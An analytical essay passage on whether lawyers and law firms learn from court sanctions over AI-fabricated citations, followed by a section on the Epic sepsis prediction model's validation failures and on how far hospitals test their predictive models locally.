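In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn used Charlotin's data to examine 114 US cases, decided between June 2023 and October 2025, in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were lawyers practicing alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. Courts identified the AI tool in 34 cases, and in 18 of those it was some version of ChatGPT.

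Small firms do not necessarily check less than large ones. Small and solo practices make up much of the American legal profession, and nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings they produce. But they have fewer resources for learning from a failure. A lawyer working alone has no colleague to review a brief and may lack time or access to a full legal database. The lawyers in *Mata* blamed a limited research subscription.

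Some lawyers may not learn from other lawyers' failures because they never hear about them. Pfefferkorn found that in many of the cases, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong, even though courts, bar associations and journalists had been warning about it. However, a lawyer facing a penalty has good reason to claim ignorance, because it sounds better than admitting to knowing the risk and not checking.

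### Courts first relied on existing rules

Some judges responded to *Mata* with their own rules. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to a Law360 count that Magesh and colleagues cite.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a rule requiring everyone who files there to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output for accuracy. The court received 13 comments, many of which argued that the rule was unnecessary because lawyers already had a duty to submit accurate information. It concluded that existing rules would be enough to deter misconduct, dropped the proposal, and posted a reminder on its website.

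In February 2026, the same court sanctioned a lawyer over a reply brief that contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that invented citations had become an even greater problem despite news stories, training courses and appeals from judges, and that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The brief defended the lawyer's own firm in a dispute over whether it had properly investigated a client's claim before suing. The court ordered her to pay $2,500 for failing to verify the AI's output and for giving misleading answers about it, and said it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

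*Fletcher* shows that existing rules did not stop the problem, but it is weak evidence that they failed to deter lawyers. Elrod relied on Charlotin's count, then 239 US cases involving lawyers, but nobody has counted the lawyers who checked their citations because they feared a penalty. The case also does not show that certification would have worked better. Pfefferkorn expects that some lawyers would certify that they understand the risks and then cite invented cases anyway.

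Other courts are now moving toward explicit duties. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing must vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The rule would apply however the lawyer produced the brief, which avoids arguments over whether a research product with AI features counts as generative AI. In its June 2026 decision in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practice before the court for six months and put the sanctioned firm under a certification requirement for two years, according to Vaquill.

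### Why the penalties may not deter

Rodriguez argues that current penalties are too weak and inconsistent. He reviewed decisions under Rule 11, the federal rule that lets judges punish lawyers for misrepresenting law or fact. Fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500. He wants to remove the "safe harbor" in these cases, which lets a lawyer escape an opponent's motion for sanctions by withdrawing the filing in time. He also wants to stop requiring proof of bad faith when a judge starts the proceedings, and to make it easier to compensate the other side.

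A rough calculation supports him on the size of the fines. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries, or 27%, with a median of $3,000. Suppose an unchecked brief has a 13% chance of containing an invented case, and half of the bad briefs end up in a recorded decision. The expected payment is

0.13 × 0.5 × 0.27 × $3,000 = $53

per brief, while checking 11 citations at $15 each costs $165. The true average payment is higher than the median suggests, because a few awards are very large. One came to $110,204. A lawyer also risks losing clients, a referral to the bar and a permanent place in a published opinion. For most lawyers these probably matter more than the fine, so it is unclear how much doubling the fines would achieve.

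Penalties also vary by court. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an order in Alabama for more than $55,000 in the other side's legal fees, along with a recommendation that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice. The library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in which two Seventh Circuit judges only reminded a lawyer to take care over what the third judge called "an astonishing number" of false citations. A lawyer who hears about the second case may conclude that little happens to people who get caught.

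A few judges have tried to use one lawyer's failure to teach others. In January 2026, a court in Florida ordered a lawyer to pay $7,000 in costs and to speak to bar associations or law students about the experience. A judge in California told another lawyer to have staff read the transcript of the hearing where the court discussed the errors. Both orders appear in Charlotin's database, but nobody seems to have checked whether the audiences changed their habits.

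### From invented cases to false quotations

The errors have changed. Elrod observed that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law that a lawyer attributes to real cases. In *Fletcher*, the brief attributed nearly all of its fabricated quotations to real court decisions. Searching for a case's name will expose an invented case, but exposing a false quotation requires opening the decision and looking for the words. Catching a misstatement of what the court decided requires reading and understanding the opinion.

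This shift could mean that lawyers have partly learned from *Mata*. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases may confirm only that each case exists, which would remove the most notorious error and leave the others. Changes in the tools could also explain the shift. A program that retrieves real cases will cite fewer fake ones, but it can still misdescribe what it finds, as Magesh and colleagues showed. Either cause would produce fewer invented cases and a larger share of false quotations, so the shift alone can't show that lawyers became more careful.

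Automated checkers have the same difficulty with subtler errors. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appellate briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The best system, built on GPT-5, searched legal databases before giving its answer. In Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of the results, it caught:

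- 100% of nonexistent citations;
- 97% of citations in which the name and the reference belonged to different cases;
- 84% of misstated holdings;
- 83% of altered quotations;
- 18% of wrong page numbers, largely because free databases often leave out the official page numbers.

It also raised many false alarms. Only about 48% of the citations it flagged were wrong, as calculated from its overall recall of 82.8% and its F1 score of 60.5%, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. A firm that used it would still need a person to review the flags, but that is much less work than reading every cited case. These results predate the newest models.

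Some lawyers do not check their work properly even after someone points out an error. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations. The lawyer who filed it admitted that he had revised it with a generative AI tool without verifying the citations, and the next day he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He had reason to know the risks, because he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not sanction the firm.

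False quotations may also make the recent fall in recorded cases look like a bigger improvement than it is, because busy judges are more likely to miss a false quotation than an invented case. If lawyers file fewer invented cases but more false quotations, Charlotin's count will fall faster than the number of bad briefs.

### What data would settle the question

A random sample of court filings from each year since 2022 would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could run the same automated checker on every brief and have people confirm what it flags, so that detection stays constant from year to year. The sample from 2022 would show how many mistakes lawyers made before ChatGPT. Errors were probably rare, but there were some, since Liu and colleagues' checker also found more than ten genuine citation typos in the old briefs.

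The sample would have to be large. If 1% of AI-assisted briefs contained a false citation in one year and 0.5% did in another, researchers would need about 4,700 AI-assisted briefs from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to know which briefs were written with AI, perhaps from confidential surveys or from courts that require lawyers to disclose AI use.

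Researchers could separate lawyers' care from the quality of the tools by giving each year's models the same drafting tasks, as Liu and colleagues did. If tools put a false citation in 13% of drafts but only 1% of filed briefs contain one, lawyers are correcting or discarding about 92% of the bad drafts. If that share rose over time, it would be good evidence that lawyers were learning.

Researchers could test whether lawyers learn from a colleague's failure by comparing filings in a court before and after a judge there punishes someone for citing invented cases. If lawyers do learn, errors should fall at other firms that file in that court, and fall further than at similar firms elsewhere. A general fall in errors would not prove this, since lawyers might be responding to their own near misses or to new software. Following the firms for several years would show whether the effect lasts,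 provided researchers exclude lawyers who have been caught before. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists a national register of sanctions among recent proposals. A register would help to date each penalty, but researchers would still need a sample of ordinary filings to see how other lawyers responded.

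## Whether a firm's own failure prevents a second one

A firm that has had to apologize to a judge for invented citations has good reason to change how it works, while lawyers at other firms may never hear about the failure. Court records show what happened at a few such firms after their first failure. The longest record is of Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, one of the 100 highest-grossing law firms in the United States.

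### Gordon Rees

In 2025 Cassie Preston, a lawyer in the firm's Atlanta office, represented a company owed money by the bankrupt Jackson Hospital in Alabama. The US Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions* (2025) describes the events. At two hearings in July, Judge Christopher Hawkins told Preston that the authorities she cited did not support her arguments. On July 29 she asked him to reconsider his rulings, in a motion that contained invented quotations and citations. The opposing lawyers pointed these out on August 21 and suggested that AI was the cause. Less than 90 minutes before the hearing on August 26, Preston filed two more documents, which reused one of the invented quotations. At the hearing she denied that anyone had used generative AI on the motion.

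Gordon Rees (2025) told the court in a written response that since June 2023 its policy had barred lawyers from releasing AI-generated material they had not verified. The firm had strengthened the policy's wording on July 30, the day after Preston's motion, without knowing about the case. Management learned of the problem only after Hawkins issued an order on August 28.

The firm then repaid the other side's legal fees in full, $35,227.20 to the hospital's lender and $20,494 to the hospital. It checked the citations in Preston's other filings in the legal database Westlaw and found one more suspect filing, in a Georgia state court. On September 19 it adopted a cite-checking policy that requires someone to check each entire brief before filing, to confirm that the citations are accurate and that the cases say what the brief claims.

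On November 20 Hawkins reprimanded Preston and revoked her permission to appear in his court, but spared the firm. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reproduces his reasoning that the firm had not acted in bad faith because it had paid the fees, investigated Preston's other work, adopted the new policy and trained its lawyers.

Thirteen days later, another federal judge criticized the firm's citations in a different case, *Villalovos-Gutierrez v. Pol*. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* quotes her finding that several citations did not support the statements they were cited for, and her warning not to file hallucinated citations. In a third case, *Huynh v. Redis Labs*, the opposing lawyers accused the same Gordon Rees partner of inventing quotations and stating the opposite of what courts had held, though they did not explicitly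 blame AI.

| Gordon Rees filing | Before or after the September 19 policy | Who says it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson Hospital, motion to reconsider | Before | The court |
| Jackson Hospital, two filings on August 26 | Before, but after the July 30 revision | The court |
| Georgia state case | Before | The firm, which suspected AI errors |
| *Villalovos-Gutierrez* | Unknown | The court |
| *Huynh v. Redis Labs* | Almost certainly after | Opposing lawyers |

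Courts often take months to rule, so the *Villalovos-Gutierrez* brief could be older than the cite-checking policy. The *Redis Labs* brief is probably newer, because the reply that accuses it of misstating cases cites the December order. But Above the Law reports no ruling on the accusation, and notes that lawyers misstated cases long before ChatGPT. Neither incident proves that anyone broke the new policy. If the accusation is right, though, the partner failed to check properly even after a personal warning from a judge.

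### A false explanation for a false rule

Preston repeated her error before the firm's leaders knew about the first one, so they had no chance to learn from it. Mullen (2026), in *Re an Office-Holder; Cork v Smith*, describes a similar case at Pinsent Masons, a global law firm. On March 20, 2026, Mullen, an insolvency judge in London, asked the firm what power he had to release departing liquidators from liability. A junior lawyer put the question to an AI tool that the firm was piloting, and it invented the text of a rule granting that power. Its answers also included repeated advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website.

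The firm's AI policy required users to check all output and a qualified person to check client work. On March 30 the partner in charge called the draft letter "good to go" without looking up the rule. A senior associate gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already approved it. The junior lawyer then asked the tool again for the rule's exact words. Its response, at 2:42 p.m., included a recommendation to check the source before filing. Nine minutes later the lawyer sent the letter. The lawyer had removed the quotation marks, but the letter still presented the invented words as the text of the rule.

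On April 14 Mullen told the firm that the words did not exist, and the junior lawyer used the same tool to write a reply. After the lawyer pasted in the real rule, the tool drafted a letter that admitted the error and withdrew the claim. The lawyer asked it instead to explain why the firm had cited the rule. The lawyer had told the senior associate, who did not know that AI was involved, that the words were a summary, and she wanted the letter to explain that. The final version told Mullen that the firm had never intended a direct quotation, which he could not accept.

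The associate checked more the second time, looking up the provisions cited in the new letter to make sure they were accurate, but she did not find out where the invented text had come from. The first failure had made her more careful about the law, but the new error was in the letter's account of what the firm had done. The partner apparently saw neither the judge's objection nor the reply.

Mullen made no final findings of fact because nobody had cross-examined the witnesses and the junior lawyer had not given a statement. He publicly admonished the firm and left the investigation to the solicitors' regulator, to which the firm had already reported itself. He wrote that a truthful explanation and an apology in April might have ended the matter.

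### After the apology

Knowing about her first failure did not stop one lawyer from repeating it. The *Sanctions Order* of June 8, 2026, from the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, concerns *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in which lawyers for both sides cited cases that did not exist. One of them, Kathleen Wilson, who practices alone and had no AI policy, had used a drafting program without verifying its output. She apologized at a hearing on January 20. On March 16 and 18 she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that contained invented cases and statutes, and she again admitted that she had not checked them.

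The Louisiana court sanctioned Wilson on April 9, two months before the Mississippi judge, Sharion Aycock, penalized her for the first failure. A judge's order, a public hearing and the prospect of punishment had not changed Wilson's habits. Whether a fine would have done so is unknown, because she had not yet received one. Aycock fined her $2,500, barred her from the court for two years and ordered her to take a course on AI.

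Kathryn Williams, on the other side, was a partner in a Texas firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify the output of its research software. She cited four nonexistent cases from the software in two filings. Aycock found that Williams knew the software did not cover Mississippi law. Most of the training courses Williams attended in 2025 included material on AI, so ignorance probably doesn't explain her failure to check the citations.

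Both women came from outside the state, so the court's rules required each to work with a Mississippi lawyer who shared responsibility for the case. The rules did not ensure that the local lawyers read the filings. Neither checked the citations in the filings that carried their signatures, and one had let Williams add his signature to documents he had not read.

### A duty that nobody enforces

Sullivan & Cromwell had more formal safeguards than any of these lawyers. In its letter of apology, quoted in Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*, the firm described them as "designed to prevent exactly this situation". It enforced only the training, by making it a condition of using AI tools. The lawyers' own verification and the separate citation review, which both failed on the emergency motion of April 9, 2026, depended on people doing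 them properly. The partner who signed the letter learned of the errors a week later, according to Above the Law (2026).

The firms with policies share this weakness. A policy requires someone to check the citations, but nothing stops that person from filing a brief unchecked, and a court's electronic filing system will accept it whether or not anyone has read the cases. Whoever prepares the document therefore decides whether to check, often close to a deadline. In *Yi Sheng Fang et al. v. Hechalou US LLC*, another firm told the court that its drafting lawyer had failed to confirm all the citations "contrary to firm policy".

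Adding reviewers helps less when they don't check independently. If a junior lawyer, an associate and a partner each independently looked up half the quotations in a letter, only one quotation in eight would go unchecked. At Pinsent Masons, the associate relied on the partner's approval, and the partner took the quotation at face value. In the Law Society of Ireland's *Pinsents' botched AI use sparks dependency alarm* (2026), Edward Levey, a barrister who specializes in professional negligence, argues that AI makes junior lawyers more confident and less likely to ask for help. He adds that it makes them look more knowledgeable than they are, so senior lawyers supervise them less closely.

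### Firms that added a check

The best-documented reform apart from Gordon Rees's followed *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prison case in Alabama. Lawyers at the defense firm had filed two motions with five false citations from ChatGPT, in breach of the firm's AI policy. According to Gordon Rees's response, which cites the case as a precedent, the defense firm then reviewed two years of the lawyers' filings in Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them. It found no other hallucinated citations. It also adopted a protocol requiring someone to confirm the existence, accuracy and relevance of every authority before filing. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco punished the lawyers and released the firm from further proceedings.

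The clean review suggests that the bad motions were unusual for those lawyers, but it covers the period before the reform, so it cannot show whether the new protocol works. Neither the account of that protocol nor Gordon Rees's description of its own policy gives a count of errors caught before filing or mentions software that blocks an unchecked brief. Both reforms go beyond a warning about AI by requiring a second check of the citations, but they still rely on people to carry it out.

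EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* concludes from *Johnson* that institutional rules offer no protection when individual lawyers ignore their duty to verify. That is true of a policy that depends on the lawyer's cooperation, but not of a built-in check. Written policies failed in these cases, as we would expect if firms need built-in checks, but none of the firms had an enforced check, so the cases can't show whether one works better.

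### How many repeats to expect

Repeat offenders may be rare. Only five lawyers appeared in more than one of the 114 cases that Pfefferkorn studied, and all five worked alone or in small firms. One accounted for four cases in 30 days. He may have filed some of the later briefs before anyone questioned the first, in which case they are weak evidence of whether he learned from it.

Other lawyers plainly had warnings. *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (Cole, 2026) describes a New York judge who imposed case-ending sanctions on a lawyer who had failed to "learn from his mistakes". Lawyers like this appear in court opinions, but firms that fixed their procedures do not, because judges do not write opinions about accurate citations.

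If each case had one responsible lawyer, Pfefferkorn's sample contained about 107 lawyers, and the five repeat offenders made up 5% of them. Whether that is low depends on how many would have reoffended if nobody had learned. Suppose that after the first failure each lawyer kept filing 20 unchecked AI-drafted briefs a year, that 13% of these contained an invented case, and that one in ten of those bad briefs led to a recorded decision. Over four months, about 8% of the lawyers would reappear in the sample. If they had instead cut their bad briefs by 90%, fewer than 1% would. The observed 5% lies between these two estimates. But if only one bad brief in 20 led to a recorded decision, the estimate without any learning would fall to about 4%, so the observed rate can't show whether the lawyers learned.

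Large firms pose a different problem, because they file so much that even a careful one may fail twice. Suppose a firm files 5,000 AI-assisted briefs a year and one in 2,500 leads to a public failure. If failures are independent, the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, gives these chances for the year after its first failure:

| Effect of the first failure | Expected repeats | Chance of none | Chance of exactly one | Chance of two or more |
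|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| Failure rate halves | 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Failure rate falls by 90% | 0.2 | 82% | 16% | 2% |

A firm that has halved its failure rate is slightly more likely to have exactly one repeat than a firm that has changed nothing. Two or more repeats would make a 90% reduction very doubtful but would still be compatible with a smaller one. Gordon Rees's two later incidents, one of uncertain date and the other an unproven accusation, are too few to show whether its lawyers became more careful. Pooling 20 firms like the one in the example would help, because we would expect 40 repeats in total if the firms had learned nothing and 20 if they had halved their failure rates.

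After a firm's first failure, other people check its work more closely. Above the Law points out that opponents now have every incentive to examine any citation from Gordon Rees. If opponents became twice as likely to catch an error, a firm that had halved its errors would have just as many public failures as before. A firm could measure its error rate without this bias by checking a random sample of its own filed briefs every few months.

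### What courts reward when they spare a firm

Hawkins and Manasco credited the firms for repaying $55,721.20 and searching old filings for errors, as well as for having policies. Those steps cost money and risked further embarrassment, so they are better signs of a serious response than a memo. The steps Hawkins required next were easier. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025) reports that the firm had to give all its lawyers his opinion and its updated policies, collect their acknowledgments and certify that it had done so. The acknowledgments are evidence that lawyers received the policies, but the reported conditions include no later check on whether anyone follows them.

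Other judges have accepted or ordered changes that are hard to verify from outside. Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) describes a California case in which a magistrate judge declined to sanction a lawyer over an allegedly fake citation. The lawyer had promptly corrected the brief and assured the court that her firm had acted to prevent another. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to create "clear procedures" at her firm. Such procedures could include an enforced check or just another written instruction.

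A good argument for leniency is that firms would have less reason to investigate old filings or admit what they found if courts punished them regardless of how they responded. Mullen's remark that candor might have ended the Pinsent Masons matter also gives firms a reason to admit errors.

But leniency can also move the blame from the firm to one lawyer. The federal bankruptcy rules normally hold a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, and Gordon Rees accepted that responsibility. But in Alabama, having a policy helped the *Johnson* firm escape sanctions. In Mississippi, Aycock treated Williams's breach of her firm's policy as evidence of bad faith. Aycock fined her $1,000 more than Wilson, who had no policy to break, though Williams had also tried to minimize her violation. The threat of personal punishment gives lawyers a stronger reason to check, but it gives their firms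 little reason to pay for a system that checks when the lawyer does not.

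## Whether hospitals test a tool more after it fails

When software flags a patient as about to become seriously ill, nobody can look up whether the warning is correct. To find out whether a risk score works, a hospital has to compare thousands of its own patients' past scores with what happened to them, a test researchers call local validation. The Epic Sepsis Model did badly in one such test after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it.

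### How an alert reaches a doctor

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection that can damage the organs. About a third of the patients who die in a hospital have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognize as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US vendor of electronic health records, released a model to help clinicians spot it sooner.

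The model is a formula that turns vital signs, lab results and other information in a patient's record into a risk score, which the software recalculates every 15 minutes. Each hospital decides how high a score must be to trigger an alert. At two public hospitals in Houston, a doctor or nurse who opens the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or more sees a pop-up that interrupts their work (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). Somebody still has to examine the patient and decide whether to order tests or antibiotics.

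### The Michigan study

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

Their main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model's AUC in Michigan was 0.63, while Epic reported between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents. An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients and doesn't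 depend on where a hospital sets the threshold, so some news reports were wrong to take 0.63 to mean that the model classified 63% of patients correctly.

At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis (the positive predictive value), so staff would have to evaluate about eight of them to find one case. The model flagged 33% of actual sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and missed the other 1,709.

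Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to about 660 of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged. That leaves 183 for whom an alert might have sped up treatment. Epic defended the model in a statement, saying it would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed (quoted in Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

Both readings are fair. The hospital would have to evaluate 38 flagged patients for each of the 183. If each evaluation took ten minutes, staff would spend a little over six hours for each of the 183, which could be worthwhile for a disease this deadly. But this calculation holds only if each patient triggers one alert and staff respond to the 38th alert as carefully as to the first.

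### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many false or unnecessary alerts start to ignore them, which clinicians call alert fatigue. Anand Habib, a doctor who co-wrote a commentary on the Michigan study, had seen it happen. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) recounts his example of a patient whose lung disease caused shortness of breath and a rapid heart rate. Sepsis warnings about the patient appeared two or three times a day, and Habib thought this made nurses worry that they were failing the patient.

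Automation complacency sets in when a tool is usually right. If the tool is usually wrong, doctors and nurses can develop alert fatigue and stop acting on its alerts while the hospital keeps it running. Ignoring an alert can be reasonable. If a doctor has just examined the patient and found another explanation for the symptoms, a warning that is right 12% of the time adds little.

A tool can also produce more alerts than staff can handle. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, sepsis alerts surged when the pandemic began. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who worked on the 2021 study, said that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

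### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag as many potential cases as possible, and had not done the tuning that should come before real use. Attending doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold, which produces fewer false alarms. This reasonably answers the complaint about alerts on 18% of patients. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the 67% already missed, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

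More fundamentally, Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

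Leaving out the late scores matters because a doctor's orders are clues to the diagnosis. The first version of the model included antibiotics among its inputs, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* describes another study, in which the model missed more cases than two simpler scores and flagged cases later than they did.

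Michigan might still have been an unusually hard place for the model, since Epic's figures came from three other sites. A study of nine hospitals from 2020 to mid-2022 gives this some support. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. But the nine AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, so even the highest was below Epic's range.

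Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan and got a pooled AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The nine-hospital study supplied 87% of the 922,754 cases, so the pooled figure mostly reflects that study and adds little independent confirmation.

### A better product

Epic released version 2 in November 2022, about 17 months after the Michigan study. It replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition of sepsis based on signs of organ damage around the time doctors suspect an infection. It also let each hospital train the model on its own patients. These changes address the critics' main complaints, so the failure probably influenced the redesign, although Epic may have been planning a new version anyway.

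Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Comparing these scores with the 0.63 from 2021 exaggerates the improvement, because the newer study included emergency patients, many of whom went home within hours and were easy to rank as low-risk. On the same visits, version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84, but version 2 still did better at every site and on every measure.

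They also found that the score needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The 60% also somewhat overstates how well the model did at Michigan. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, and the study excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that began in that period. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42%.

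Two other health systems near Boston ran version 2 silently, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the test at Mass General Brigham, which first trained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient visits. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients whom doctors admitted from the emergency room, who are harder to tell apart. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the test at Tufts Medicine, which used the model without training it on local data.

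| Study | Version | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues, Michigan | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four systems | 2, locally trained | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | 2, locally trained | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
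| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts | 2, not locally trained | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

At the same sensitivity, alerts from version 2 are right about twice as often as alerts from version 1, but most are still false. The last column counts each patient only once. Tuttle and colleagues judged the scores hour by hour, as a clinician would see them, and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Measured this way, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

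Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a while after the first. But in a simulation at Tufts, muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC further, to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms suppressed later correct warnings. A hospital that mutes alerts to reduce alert fatigue therefore needs to test the muting as well as the model.

### Hospitals that kept the old version

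Harris Health, which runs the two Houston hospitals, switched on version 1 on December 4, 2022. The Michigan results had been public for nearly 18 months, and Epic had released version 2 the month before. Harris Health used a threshold of 6 for pop-up alerts to doctors and nurses. Ostermayer and colleagues say Epic recommended that setting, although in 2021 the company had said the setting suited a rapid response team better.

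In 2023 the alert appeared in 7,183 of 145,885 emergency visits. By the study's six-hour measure, it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. Harris Health did check the tool, collecting data on the model before launch, and its staff helped publish these results, but researchers elsewhere had already found that this version performed poorly.

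Other organizations did not abandon the model either. Epic counted 170 customers using it in June 2021. By May 2025, according to Dutta and colleagues, 125 organizations used version 1 and 78 used version 2. Three months later, the figures were more than 100 and 95, respectively. Total use grew after the failure, which is the opposite of what algorithm aversion predicts. Four years later, more organizations were still using the version that had failed than its replacement.

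Even Michigan did not switch its alerts from version 1 until November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had exposed the problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues say the hospitals in their study depended on the models for patient care and could not turn off alerts to run a silent comparison. Moving to version 2 also takes work. Mass General Brigham had to match the model's inputs to its own records before training the model.

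The failure seems to have changed the product more than hospitals' choice of product. The silent tests in Boston are the best sign of more careful checking, because they came before any clinician relied on the scores. But large academic systems have the data scientists to run such tests and might have run them even without the failure. Surveys are needed to find out whether ordinary hospitals test more.

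### What hospitals report about testing

In its 2023 annual survey on hospitals' information technology, the American Hospital Association asked for the first time what share of their predictive models hospitals had evaluated for accuracy with their own data. Two analyses of the answers seem to contradict each other. The University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* reports that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy, while ONC, the federal health technology office, reports 80%.

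ONC and the Minnesota study probably reported different figures because they counted different answers. ONC's 80% combines the 63% of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models with the 17% that had tested some or a few. Minnesota's 61% is close to the first group alone. For tests of bias, Minnesota's 44% matches ONC's share for all or most models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), a related analysis that shares an author with the Minnesota study, also counted only hospitals that had evaluated most or all of their models.

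The distinction matters for what changed in 2024:

| Hospitals using predictive AI that tested its accuracy | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models | 63% | 71% |
| All or most, members of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| All or most, independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| All or most, customers of the leading records vendor | 69% | 80% |
| All or most, customers of other vendors | 53% | 52% |

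Few hospitals started testing for the first time, but many extended testing to more of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same rise, from 62.6% to 70.7%, concentrated in hospitals that belonged to larger systems or used the leading vendor, Epic. Version 2 of the sepsis model may have caused some of the increase, because it encourages local training, and a hospital that has gathered data for training can easily use them for a test. Epic's customers are also larger and richer on average, and might have tested more for other reasons.

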